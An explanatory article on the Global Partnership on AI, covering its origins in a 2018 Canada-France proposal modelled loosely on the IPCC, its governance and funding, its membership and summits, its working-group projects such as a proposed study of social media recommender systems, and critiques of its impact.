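# The Global Partnership on AI: origins, work and merger with the OECD's AI programme

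## From a proposed international panel to the launch of 2020

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an intergovernmental body that promotes the responsible development and use of AI. Its members are 46 countries and the European Union, and more than 500 experts from government, research, industry and civil society take part in its work, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Canada and France proposed it in 2018, fifteen founding members launched it in June 2020, and it merged with the OECD's AI programme in July 2024. EU law uses the same abbreviation for "general-purpose AI", which is unrelated to the partnership.

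The OECD, or Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries that compares national policies and agrees common standards. In May 2019 its members adopted a Recommendation on AI, better known as the OECD AI Principles. It contains five principles for the responsible use of AI and five recommendations to governments, none of them legally binding. More than 40 countries supported the Principles by June 2020, when GPAI began (OECD, 2020). The G7 is a forum of seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Canada held its one-year presidency in 2018, France in 2019 and the United States in 2020. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations body in which scientists assess climate research for governments.

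### The Canadian and French proposals of 2018

The G7's innovation ministers adopted a statement on AI in Montréal on 28 March 2018. The next day, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, presented a national AI strategy and, according to Miailhe (2018) in *AI & Global Governance*, proposed an international panel on AI. On 7 June, Macron and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, turned the idea into a joint project. In the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Government of Canada, the two governments called for an "international study group" that could become a global point of reference for research results and best practices.

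The group would include government experts and recognised experts from science, industry and civil society. They would analyse scientific, technical and socio-economic information to help governments see where AI was heading and what its use would lead to. The group "must be able to work independently", and a small permanent structure would support it. Its scope and governance were not yet settled. A task force would recommend both by the end of the year, and the results would go to the G7.

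The comparison with climate science came from Macron's speech on 12 November to the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting. In *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*, Macron (2018) promised to use the coming French G7 presidency to create "an equivalent of the renowned IPCC for artificial intelligence". He wanted the OECD to support it on innovation and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, to support it on ethics.

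In December 2018 Trudeau and ministers from both countries announced a mandate for the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI), as the body was now called. The mandate, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, kept the phrase "global point of reference" from June but gave the panel a much more ambitious role. The panel would "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI", and its analysis would guide policy. It would write reports and assessments when members asked for them, set up working groups, and follow the work of the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN to find gaps. It would cover subjects ranging from technical advances to geopolitics and cultural diversity. The mandate also added international organisations to the list of partners. It did not repeat the June sentence about working independently.

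The participating countries had not yet been decided. Mounir Mahjoubi, France's secretary of state for digital affairs, expected G7 and EU countries to take part, according to Engadget's *Canada and France will explore AI ethics with an international panel* (2018).

### How far the panel followed the IPCC

The IPCC reviews published research and does none of its own. Its authors write a full assessment every five to seven years, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present. The mandate of December 2018 relies on the IPCC's standing more than it follows this method.

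| | IPCC | IPAI, mandate of December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition | Common reference for governments worldwide | "Global point of reference" on AI |
| Experts | Researchers from many disciplines | Researchers from many disciplines, with industry and civil society |
| Reports | Full assessments in a regular cycle | Reports and assessments "at the request of its members" |
| Governments and the text | Line-by-line approval of summaries | No approval procedure |
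| Policy | Informs policy without prescribing it | Analysis meant to guide policy |

Much of the IPCC's authority arguably comes from the two procedures that Canada and France left out: a regular reporting cycle and line-by-line approval by governments. A regular cycle covers awkward subjects whether or not a member asks for them. Line-by-line approval is slow and can weaken the wording, but it makes it hard for governments to dispute later what they have accepted. A panel that reports on request has neither advantage, though it can move faster, which matters because AI changes quickly.

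Commentators disagreed about whether the IPCC model suited AI. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the think tank The Future Society, argued that AI resembled climate change in its complexity and uncertainty, and that a panel could supply facts and benchmarks for measuring progress. He granted that the IPCC had faults. Critics found its statements of certainty imprecise and its syntheses insensitive to political and cultural context. An AI panel would also have to decide how to treat reports published outside peer-reviewed journals, some of which were solid and others alarmist.

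The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the plan, rejected the analogy, arguing that climate science deals with an objective truth, while no panel of this kind can settle ethical questions. The objection is strong for some of the mandate's sample themes, such as "Equity, Responsibility and Public Good", but much weaker for the future of work, where much of the dispute is about facts.

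Malik Ghallab, a French computer scientist who helped to plan the body, said in October 2019 that the IPCC had inspired it but that it would probably work differently (*Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable*, CNRS Le journal).

### From the draft declaration to Biarritz

On 16 May 2019, after a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris, Canada and France published two drafts for discussion. One was a declaration for future participants to accept. The Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists ten shared values, among them human rights, sustainable development, open data and software, narrower digital divides, and democratic institutions including the free market and a free press. The December mandate had covered the "adoption" of AI, and the declaration extended this to its development and use. Participants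 would review the arrangement within three years of the launch.

The other draft, the Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), set out how the panel would be organised. A yearly high-level meeting would set the direction. A steering committee with members from states, industry, science and civil society would meet two or three times a year. The experts would gather once a year in a Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary "to produce report", with working groups under it. This design was a step closer to the IPCC, since a yearly report is at least regular, and participating countries would commit to "consider and advance" the panel's conclusions. The plan also provided for an "independent Secretariat". The corresponding sentence in the French version, the Direction générale des Entreprises' *Groupe international d'experts en intelligence artificielle*,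 does not include the word "independent". The panel's French name echoed that of the IPCC, the Groupe d'experts intergouvernemental sur l'évolution du climat.

Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest by then, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). The United States was the only G7 country missing. According to the same release, the formal launch would take place at the G7 summit in Biarritz that August.

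The G7 leaders did not launch the body at Biarritz. In paragraph 8 of the *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), dated 26 August, they only "acknowledge" the initiative of Canada and France "as well as other related initiatives", and welcome the OECD's willingness to support their work on AI. The paragraph also gives the body a new name, the Global Partnership on AI, which drops "Panel", the word that had tied it to the IPCC.

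The plan for the secretariat changed too. That same month, the *Nature* editorial *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019) had called on governments to shield the group from undue influence. In October, at a forum in Paris, Macron announced that the OECD would host the secretariat and that centres of expertise in Paris and Montréal would support the work, according to a timeline in the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. Using an established organisation was legally and administratively convenient, but OECD staff answer to the OECD's member governments, which made the secretariat less independent than the office proposed in the May draft.

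Support was weaker at this point than the list of interested governments suggests. Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019) reported that French and Canadian officials were still doing most of the negotiating in November. Koichi Akaishi, the Japanese vice minister for innovation policy, told the outlet that Japan was not taking part in the talks because the idea was "not so clear for us at the moment".

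### The American refusal and entry

The Trump administration had objected that too much attention to regulation would hamper American innovation, according to a May 2020 Associated Press story published by WIC News as *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020). By then the United States held the G7 presidency and had decided to join.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, gave China as one reason for the US to join. He accused it of "twisting technology" in ways that threaten civil liberties, and said that Chinese companies were trying to shape UN standards on facial recognition. *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), the White House's excerpt of a 27 May op-ed, also presents GPAI as a choice by democracies against authoritarian uses of AI. Kratsios conceded that the administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements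 but called GPAI important as a check on China, according to the South China Morning Post's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China*.

Kratsios's other reason was that the body had changed. According to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020), American negotiators had worked to make clear that it "would not be a standard-setting or policymaking body". Kratsios had an obvious interest in presenting US entry as a negotiating success, but the texts partly support his account. The 2018 mandate describes analysis to guide AI policy, while the 2020 founding statement describes research and "applied activities" to connect theory with practice.

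The Brookings commentary *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) gives a fuller account of American influence. It says that Canada and France saw the panel as a check on the American free-market approach, and that the United States joined partly to shape the panel and to build a coalition that would isolate China. It attributes three further changes to American involvement, though the documents from 2019 and 2020 support some of these claims better than others.

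The Biarritz text already used the name GPAI instead of IPAI, nine months before the United States joined. Brookings therefore has the sequence wrong when it attributes the change to American membership, saying that the administration wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change. The American president was among the leaders who issued the Biarritz text, so American pressure during the drafting is quite possible. But Brookings is the only source for the climate motive. In the press reports of May 2020, Kratsios talked about China and regulation, not climate.

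The choice of the OECD as host also came before the United States joined. Macron had wanted OECD support since November 2018 and announced in October 2019 that the OECD would host the secretariat. American entry therefore cannot have caused the choice, though the United States may well have favoured it, as Brookings holds, and may have found it easier to join as a result.

American influence is more plausible on the OECD AI Principles. The draft declaration of May 2019 had its own list of ten values, which the founding statement of 2020 replaced with a reference to the OECD Recommendation. The United States, as an OECD member, had already accepted the Recommendation, so it could sign the statement on that basis without making a new commitment. Again, only Brookings reports that the Americans suggested the change. The chronology in its commentary also needs some care, since it puts the Canadian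 and French G7 presidencies in 2017 and 2018, a year too early.

### The launch

G7 technology ministers agreed on 28 May 2020 to launch the partnership, and some press reports give that day as its beginning. It formally began on 15 June, the date of GPAI's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The fifteen founders were the seven G7 countries, the European Union, and Australia, India, Korea, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore and Slovenia. They included every government that had shown interest in May 2019, Japan among them, and six that had joined since: Australia, Korea, Mexico, Singapore, Slovenia and the United States.

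The founders agreed to support human-centric AI in line with human rights and "shared democratic values", as the OECD Recommendation sets them out. Experts from industry, civil society, governments and universities would work in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. They would also look at how AI could help with COVID-19. A Council and a Steering Committee would govern the body, and the OECD would provide the Secretariat and be a permanent observer. Canada would host the first plenary of experts that December.

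Over two years of drafting, the proposal had changed from a study group that would analyse information for governments to a partnership that would also run projects. The partnership's purpose was less settled than its structure. The founders still wrote of guiding the development and use of AI, which is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's assurance that the body would make no policy, and Science|Business reported in June 2020 that the new panel would "draw up guidelines". Experts and governments later clashed over this point.

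The founding documents are good evidence of what governments intended and were prepared to sign. Officials also wrote them to attract members, which tends to favour broad aims over firm terms, and they contain little about money. Science|Business reported that Canada had committed up to C$15 million over five years. The other fourteen members' contributions were not yet known. Records from the years after the launch are needed to show whether the experts had the resources and freedom to do the work the documents describe.

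## How the partnership was organised, who joined and what its summits did

GPAI's experts proposed and carried out its projects, while member governments approved the programme and supplied most of the money. GPAI's rules are in its *Terms of Reference* (2022), which ministers adopted in Tokyo on 22 November 2022 to replace an earlier version. Membership created no legally binding rights or obligations, so GPAI's reports and declarations did not bind members.

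Under these terms GPAI worked on the use of AI and on putting the OECD AI Principles into practice. It did not work on "developing high-level AI norms or policy" or on national defence. This was close to what Kratsios had promised in 2020, but some of the experts had a larger role in mind. Joanna Shields, a former British minister who chaired the experts until 2022, wrote in the foreword to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* that GPAI's role was to "uphold global accountability and set the standards" for using AI.

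### The bodies and their powers

| Body | Who took part | Main powers from November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial Council | Ministers from all members, once a year | Admitted members, approved yearly themes and new expertise centres |
| Executive Council | Officials from all members, three times a year | Approved projects and budgets, appointed experts |
| Steering Committee | Six government and six expert representatives | Combined project proposals into a yearly work plan |
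| Multistakeholder Experts Group | All GPAI experts | Suggested themes, reviewed outputs, wrote an annual report |
| Working groups | Experts on one subject | Proposed and carried out projects |

The Secretariat at the OECD served the Council and the Steering Committee, and under the terms it had no role in the substance of the experts' work. The expertise centres helped the experts run their projects. The Montréal centre, CEIMIA, supported the working groups on responsible AI and data governance. The Paris centre, at the French computer science institute Inria, supported the groups on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation.

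The responsible AI group looked for ways to turn ethical principles into practical tools, such as audits and impact assessments. The data governance group covered the collection and sharing of data used in AI systems, including the rights of the people the data describe. The future of work group studied AI in the workplace, and the innovation and commercialisation group tried to help companies, especially small ones, adopt AI.

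Experts served as individuals for three-year terms and did not represent their country or employer. Each GPAI member could nominate up to three experts, and from 2021 others could apply on their own behalf. GPAI did not pay the experts and, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), expected each to contribute six to eight hours a month, or roughly two working weeks a year. Most were academics at first. In GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2020), academics made up 63% of the group's 30 members, compared with 17% from the private sector, and the group wanted a better balance.

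### One project from proposal to publication

Each year the ministers approved a list of themes for the experts' work. The country next in line to chair the Council drafted the list, taking the experts' suggestions into account. One project, for example, dealt with privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse data without exposing the personal information in it. In their 2022 annual report the experts named these technologies as a priority and recommended that governments experiment with them.

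The working groups sent project proposals to the Steering Committee, which combined them into a work plan. The committee had to consult a group before changing its proposal. The plan then went to the Executive Council, which decided by a two-thirds vote if any member objected. The experts therefore proposed the projects, though governments could choose the themes and turn a project down.

The group picked at least three experts to lead each approved project. Approval did not guarantee funding, so the expertise centre looked for contributions from governments or other partners. Singapore provided C$1.5 million for the privacy project, according to CEIMIA's *Activity Report* for the period to March 2024. The 2022 terms required a centre to announce any such funding or collaboration in advance if it was significant. A single member could block the arrangement by objecting, but had less power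 over the project itself.

The experts sent a working draft or a progress report to the Steering Committee and the Executive Council for comment. Every project lead had to approve the final text, and the experts alone were responsible for it. Governments had no formal power to rewrite it, unlike the IPCC's summaries. This gave the experts more freedom, but governments had no part in the conclusions and could easily ignore them. After the full experts' group reviewed the output, it went to the ministers, who would "welcome" and discuss it and could issue recommendations based on it. A disclaimer in each publication identified whose views it contained and distinguished them from the OECD's.

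CEIMIA lists an introductory technical demonstration of a privacy-enhancing technology among its results for 2023–24. It describes the project as the first multilateral collaboration to demonstrate the technology.

The 2022 revision gave governments more control over this system. Until then, the Steering Committee had six non-government members and five from governments, and it assessed countries that applied to join. The revision added a sixth government seat, which ended the experts' majority. It also moved the assessment of applicants to the Executive Council, where only governments sit, though the Steering Committee could still send its views. The committee could no longer set up working groups, only propose them. Ministers said the revision was meant to strengthen dialogue between members and experts.

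### Who paid

Members financed the Secretariat through contributions that were formally voluntary. Under the terms from 2022, each member was expected to pay an equal share, so Senegal would contribute as much as the United States unless the Council made an exception. None of this money went to the expertise centres, which depended on their host countries and on what they could raise.

Canada's share of the funding is the best documented. According to Mila's *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence officially launched*, the federal government promised up to C$10 million at the launch for the Montréal centre and GPAI, and Quebec promised C$5 million. Quebec had first offered its grant in March 2018 to bring an international AI organisation to Montréal, some months before Macron and Trudeau made their joint proposal.

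The Government of Canada disclosed a contribution of C$8,818,000 from its regional development agency for Quebec to Montréal International, the city's promotion agency, which led the creation of CEIMIA. The grant covered July 2020 to September 2025 and was for the operating costs of a new international AI organisation in Montréal. The disclosure does not name CEIMIA, but the recipient, purpose and dates all match. The sum is lower than the C$10 million promised, but this may not mean a cut, because the promise also covered GPAI itself.

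CEIMIA reports that it put more than C$3.5 million of seed money into projects and obtained more than C$7.7 million from others. The contributions it lists add up to somewhat more, about C$8.6 million:

| Source | Amount (C$) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.3 million | Data justice and data trusts |
| United Kingdom | 2.1 million over three years | Database to support carbon neutrality |
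| Singapore | 1.5 million | Privacy-enhancing technologies |
| Centres of excellence in four countries | 584,000 | Joint projects |
| Philanthropic donors | 475,000 | Projects with Canadian experts or with poorer countries |
| International Development Research Centre, Canada | 435,000 | Projects for low- and middle-income countries |
| Source not named | 200,000 | Making French-language content easier to find online |

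CEIMIA compiled these figures to show its success in raising money, and they cover its own projects as well as GPAI's. They still show how much the work depended on a few governments. The United Kingdom supplied well over half of the total, all of it for subjects it chose or at least liked. A project without such a sponsor had only seed money and the experts' unpaid time.

The French contribution is much harder to establish because no comparable figure for the Paris centre is readily available. France's state audit office, the Cour des comptes, found in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that the state had spent about €1.3 billion on the first phase of its AI strategy, from 2018 to 2022, and had kept incomplete track of the money. That finding concerns the whole strategy, but it may help explain why the cost of one small centre is hard to find.

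### Who could join

Membership nearly doubled in two and a half years. The totals below count the European Union as one member.

| Date | Members | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 15 | The founders |
| December 2020 | 19 | Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain |
| November 2021 | 25 | Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Ireland, Israel, Sweden |
| November 2022 | 29 | Argentina, Senegal, Serbia, Türkiye |

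An applicant had to send a letter explaining why it wanted to join and endorsing the values in the OECD Recommendation. Countries that had not adhered to the Recommendation could endorse the same principles in an annex to GPAI's terms, without signing up to an OECD instrument. Governments then assessed the applicant's commitment to those values, its record in promoting responsible AI "grounded in human rights" at home and abroad, and the AI expertise in its region. If any member objected, admission required a two-thirds majority. Ministers could also vote by the same majority to expel a member that no longer acted on the shared values.

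Al-Monitor's *Israel joins international artificial intelligence group* (2021) reported from the Paris summit that GPAI had accepted Israel and four other countries and turned down four, at least for the time being. Official lists imply that six countries joined that year, not five. Renaud Vedel, who coordinated France's AI strategy, told Al-Monitor that GPAI's members had advanced AI technologies and believed in equality and democracy as the OECD promotes them.

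China was not a member, and it is not on the OECD's current list. The terms did not exclude any country by name, but a Chinese application would have had to pass a human rights assessment and win the votes of member governments, one of which had joined partly to counter China. The result was a fairly like-minded group with few members from poorer regions. Senegal was the only African member in 2023.

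### Montréal, Paris and Tokyo

The yearly summit combined a meeting of ministers with a plenary of the experts. The host country became chair of the Council at its summit and held the position for the following year.

Canada hosted the first summit online on 3 and 4 December 2020, six months after the launch. More than 200 experts reviewed the working groups' early progress, according to GPAI's account. The Council met for the first time and admitted UNESCO as an observer, as India Education Diary reported in *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer*. This gave the agency a smaller version of the role Macron had wanted for it in 2018. The first Steering Committee also took office. The French news site ActuIA listed its five government members as France, Canada, the United States, Italy and Japan, all from the G7. The 2022 revision reserved one seat for an emerging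 or developing country.

At the Paris summit in November 2021, Canada handed the chair to France. The Canadian innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, encouraged members to use the experts' proposals and recommendations. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit* (2021) gives the responsible AI group's presentation at COP26, that year's UN climate conference, as an example of GPAI's growing influence. The group had presented a draft roadmap on AI and climate change there, so its work had reached an audience outside GPAI, but this does not show that any government followed the roadmap.

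GPAI's first ministerial declaration came from Tokyo, where ministers met on 21 and 22 November 2022, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (2022). The ministers also adopted the new terms of reference, admitted four members and elected India as the next chair. In the declaration, published by GPAI (2022), they oppose "unlawful and irresponsible use" of AI but give no examples.

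The declaration is cautious about the experts' work. That year's annual report had asked governments to consider which projects to adopt, either by joining a project's steering group or by helping to put its results into practice. The ministers welcomed the experts' contributions but only took note of their recommendations on AI trends and topics, which in diplomatic language stops short of agreement. They did support a pooled fund for projects, which would have made the experts less dependent on individual sponsors. The new terms made the fund conditional on further rules, and the ministers did not mention it in their declaration a year later.

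### India and the New Delhi declaration

India and Singapore were the only founding countries outside the OECD. India's turn as chair therefore tested whether a partnership built on OECD principles, with a secretariat in Paris, could take up the priorities of a large developing country.

Japan led the Council in 2023, with India as Incoming Support Chair, and India became lead chair for 2024. Some Indian coverage, including LatestLY's *India Calls on Global AI Group Members to Come Up with Framework*, put the start of India's turn a year too early, reporting in November 2022 that India had assumed the chair in Tokyo. The Incoming Support Chair proposed the next year's themes, and India probably used the post to put agriculture on the agenda.

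The ministers met in New Delhi on 13 December 2023. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), they supported India's intention to promote "equitable access to critical resources for AI research and innovation", including computing power, high-quality and diverse datasets, software and testing facilities. India's aim was practical, because countries without these resources may be unable to build their own AI systems even if they agree to every principle of responsible AI. The ministers also made sustainable agriculture a new priority and promised to seek more members among low- and middle-income countries.

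India got its subjects into the text but secured few firm commitments. The ministers supported its "intention" but pledged no money or computing capacity. Access also had to comply with intellectual property and data protection law, so the owners of valuable data and software could refuse it.

The Indian government described the outcome in more ambitious terms than the declaration did. In Rediff's news agency report *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023), the minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar emphasised that AI's benefits should reach all countries, including the Global South. The agency also wrote of a commitment to drive a "global governance framework". Neither "Global South" nor "global governance framework" appears in the declaration. On regulation, the ministers affirmed only that they would continue to work within their own jurisdictions, and they expressed general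 support for developing governance mechanisms collaboratively.

In New Delhi, the members also agreed to Japan's proposal for a third expertise centre, in Tokyo, according to the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2025). The G7 leaders had called for closer project work with GPAI that October. The centre would be at the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) and would support work on generative AI.

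The ministers went further than they had in Tokyo on using the experts' work, committing to "undertaking the adoption of relevant projects" in line with each country's circumstances. They also reaffirmed their dedication to GPAI's "independent and unique identity". Less than three months later, on 7 March 2024, the Executive Council discussed a concept note on joining forces with the OECD, according to the note's final version (GPAI, 2024).

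### What the official records leave out

These records are reliable on rules, dates and membership, but less so on how well the partnership worked. Ministers publish only what all of them can accept, and the declarations do not mention the four rejected applications that Al-Monitor reported. They also do not show how much the centres' host countries influenced the experts' agenda, although critics later complained that Canada and France controlled the work.

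The largest gap concerns how the results were used. The terms of reference did not require members to respond to reports or explain what they had done with them. Neither the Tokyo nor the New Delhi declaration names a project that a government had adopted. CEIMIA counted 50 deliverables from 28 projects by March 2024 and classed 34 of them as applied, but a tool can be ready for practical use even if no ministry or company has used it.

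## What the working groups produced and how the body was judged

GPAI's four working groups ran thirteen projects in 2022, and the experts reviewed them that November in an annual report for GPAI's members. The groups had grown since the launch, with responsible AI rising from 30 members in 2020 to 64 experts from 25 countries. Data governance had 43 experts, and innovation and commercialisation had 42. The report's annex lists 36 people for the future of work group, whose own entry repeats the responsible AI text by mistake.

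### What governments and companies took up

The responsible AI group began its climate project with a roadmap for using AI against climate change. The data governance group ran one project to demonstrate privacy-enhancing technologies and another that studied data trusts, in which trustees manage data on behalf of the people who provide it or whom it describes. The future of work group wrote principles for fair work with AI, and the innovation group built an online portal to help small firms adopt AI.

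| Project | Published or built by November 2022 | Uptake in the annual report |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Roadmap, guide for the electricity sector, report on biodiversity, joint report with the OECD on the environmental effects of AI computing | The United Kingdom funded a data catalogue for cutting emissions |
| Privacy-enhancing technologies | Choice of two test cases, pandemics and urban transport | Singapore agreed to support the demonstrations |
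| Data trusts | Review of designs and laws, studies of three possible uses | None listed |
| Fair work | Report with ten principles | None listed |
| Small firms | Portal and two self-assessment indices | France, Germany, Poland and Singapore field-tested the portal |

The climate project has the clearest link between advice and action. The British government put the roadmap's first recommendation into practice by supporting a shared data resource for AI developers. The resource was still being built, so it was too early to tell whether it would help reduce emissions.

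The annual report classifies Singapore's partnership on privacy as "government adoption". This overstates Singapore's involvement, because it was supporting a trial of the technology, a much earlier stage than using it in a public service.

The data trust project looked at how trusts might serve cyclists in London, small farmers in India and people displaced by climate change in Peru. The experts then worked on climate migration around Lake Chad and asked governments to invest in institutions that look after data. Their main example of a successful institution was UK Biobank, a collection of health data that dates from 2006 and was created without GPAI's involvement.

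The ten principles for fair work cover matters such as safety, equity and lasting jobs. The experts developed them in consultation with governments, employers and workers, and planned to score organisations against them with the help of Fairwork, a research project that rates companies' working conditions. They had yet to carry out their first detailed case study of an organisation applying the principles. The same working group had collected 140 examples of AI in workplaces in more than 15 countries, many through interviews by students.

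The portal for small firms involved the most governments. Firms could use it to rate their own readiness for AI, look at examples from their industry and find a supplier. A second index rated the suppliers to keep out those that were not mature enough. Four countries had tested the portal, but the experts wrote that members still needed to deploy it. They did not say how many firms had started using AI as a result.

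### The proposal to test social media from the inside

The experts on social media left an unusually full account of what happened to their proposal. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022) concerns the software that chooses which posts each user sees. This software, called a recommender system, learns from what users click, like or share, but users can respond only to posts it has already chosen. It may therefore offer each person an ever narrower range of content. People are also slightly more likely to share angry or hostile political messages than other messages, so in theory the process could lead some users towards extremism.

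Research from outside the companies had not settled whether this happens. One team followed YouTube's recommendations with automated accounts and found that they could lead to more extreme right-wing channels, but another team used YouTube's public data and found that recommendations led towards moderate channels. Both methods had serious weaknesses, because a real recommender system responds to what it has learned about a particular person. The automated accounts had almost no viewing history, and the public data described recommendations to an anonymous viewer.

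Companies already use a better method, the A/B test, to improve their products. A company divides users at random into groups, gives each group a different version of the recommender system and compares the groups' average behaviour. With large random groups, other influences on users should balance out, so a clear difference is good evidence of the system's effect. The experts proposed that companies use such tests to find out whether their systems change users' attitudes to terrorist and violent extremist content.

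The study would have three phases:

1. **Design.** Outside researchers and company engineers would agree on the question and the measurements. Lawyers would check that the plan protected users' privacy and the company's trade secrets. The researchers would register the plan in advance, so that the company could not select favourable results later.
2. **Implementation.** Company staff would run the study, and outside researchers bound by a confidentiality agreement would check that they followed the plan.
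3. **Publication.** Both sides would publish a scientific paper that contained only results for large groups of users.

Measuring the effect would be difficult because platforms remove terrorist content as soon as they identify it. The experts suggested using stored records from earlier tests, which might include posts that the company identified only later. Another option was to measure engagement with related material, such as hate speech.

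Twitter had already shown that such a study was possible. When it introduced its recommender system in 2016, it kept a random group of users on a feed in reverse chronological order. Huszár and colleagues (2022) compared more than 11 million of these users with more than 46 million who had the recommender system. Users with the system were often more than twice as likely to see political posts, and the published results contained no information about individuals. But the system generally amplified far-left and far-right politicians less than moderate ones, so the findings gave only limited support to the concern about extremism.

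### Where the experts took the proposal

New Zealand's government put the experts in touch with Twitter. The government and Twitter had worked closely since March 2019, when a terrorist livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch. Twitter informally offered to run the study, but wanted to combine it with new privacy software from OpenMined, an open-source community, and talks on that plan did not continue. Knott and colleagues were willing to use the software but saw no need to wait for it, since Huszár and colleagues had managed without it.

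The experts also took part in the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which technology companies founded to share information about terrorist content. One of its working groups included the proposal among three possible pilot studies. Some members asked whether accepting a platform's terms of service amounted to consent to such research. Others worried about giving outside researchers access to private data, or doubted that the companies' testing software would suit the purpose. The working group recommended separate technical and legal meetings with selected companies, but by November 2022 the experts knew of none that had been scheduled. No company engineers belonged to the group, so the experts heard every technical objection second-hand.

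The proposal got furthest in the Christchurch Call, an initiative that New Zealand and France started in 2019 to eliminate terrorist content online. In July 2022 the British and New Zealand prime ministers promised "research pilots" on the effects of algorithms. In September, New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft announced a joint project with OpenMined to build tools for outside researchers. The project had no completion date. News of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter arrived just as the experts' report went to press.

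No company had run the proposed study by then. The experts' plan for 2023, published that same month, still included a study with a social media company, but its stated aim was to find ways to modify recommender systems. In their own report, the social media experts insisted that their study was only meant to find out whether there was a problem. CEIMIA's *Governance and Human Rights*, a project page that lists publications from 2023, still refers to what the exercise "could" reveal. It also describes a plan to work with EU bodies on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. This change was sensible because the law can compel large platforms to provide data on how they test their recommender systems, while the earlier proposal depended on their voluntary cooperation.

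Knott and colleagues wrote that they had spent the first year on technical work and the second "essentially" lobbying, which GPAI had not chosen them to do. Two other projects, on drug discovery and the environment, had also moved from technical work to lobbying. The most productive partner Knott's group had outside New Zealand was a unit of the British Home Office that also belonged to the counter-terrorism forum's working group. GPAI had 25 member governments at the time, yet the experts still asked for officials to take part regularly in projects and explain how government works.

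In 2023 the same group proposed that companies releasing generative AI should also provide a tool to detect its output. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. The rule resembles the proposal, but that alone does not establish influence, since watermarking was already widely discussed. Digital Watch's *GPAI* (2023), a summary of a conference session that October, credits GPAI with a pivotal role on detection mechanisms and reports that some countries had put its guidelines into legislation. The summary is weak evidence because an AI system wrote it, it names no country or law, and the session took place before EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act.

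### What counted as impact

The experts' annual report states that the social media project had "successfully pushed for the implementation of pilot projects" in the two forums. The forums had taken up the idea of pilots, but the report's entry on the project does not mention that no company had run the study.

The wording reflects how GPAI's experts defined impact, which covered what a project had delivered and how it contributed to GPAI's priorities and the UN Sustainable Development Goals, 17 global aims such as better health and education. A project could therefore have an impact before anyone outside GPAI had used its results. One project, a website where workers and companies could try out AI, counted towards the education goal partly because students had designed the site. This measure is useful for checking whether a project kept to its plan, but finding out whether it made a difference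 would require knowing who used the results, what they did differently and whether they would have done it anyway.

CEIMIA, the Montréal centre, went further and included the adoption of results among its indicators, along with new knowledge and education. It reported in 2024 that it had met or exceeded its targets, though this was a self-assessment, as the annual report was.

The experts recognised that governments were not involved enough. Their "overarching priority" for 2023 was a stronger connection with member governments, and the first of their twelve recommendations asked members to adopt projects. They gave four examples of successful collaboration, three with the United Kingdom's government and one with Singapore's. The projects covered data institutions, privacy, data justice (the fair treatment of communities in the collection and use of data) and climate data. In the report's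 final section, the experts called for a move "from recommendations to practical implementation".

The experts were partly responsible. In ten of the twelve recommendations, they only asked members to "consider" something. In one, they suggested considering the merits of "either a formal AI regulation framework or industry guidelines", without recommending either or giving further detail. A government could hardly adopt or reject such advice. The proposal for a series of public competitions in responsible AI was more concrete, with possible criteria for winning projects and a budget that could start at about 250,000 (the currency is not given).

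### The Brookings diagnosis

The Brookings commentary of September 2024 is much more critical. Its author, Andrew Wyckoff, had been the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, and his responsibilities had included its AI work. He knew GPAI well, but its work overlapped with that of his former directorate, and he concluded that the OECD would fix GPAI's problems. He identifies three faults.

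The first was that Canada and France controlled the work. Because the centres in Montréal and Paris organised the working groups, other members felt little ownership, and even the OECD had no clear way to contribute. CEIMIA's own activity report partly supports this. One of the centre's five strategic objectives was to showcase AI expertise from Quebec and the rest of Canada, an awkward aim for a centre serving an international partnership, and 56% of the projects it supported involved Canadian experts or organisations. But the claim that two countries oversaw "all the substantive work" is overstated. Member governments approved the projects, and only three of the eight working group co-chairs in 2022 came from Canada or France. The others came from Germany, India, Singapore, Slovenia and the United Kingdom.

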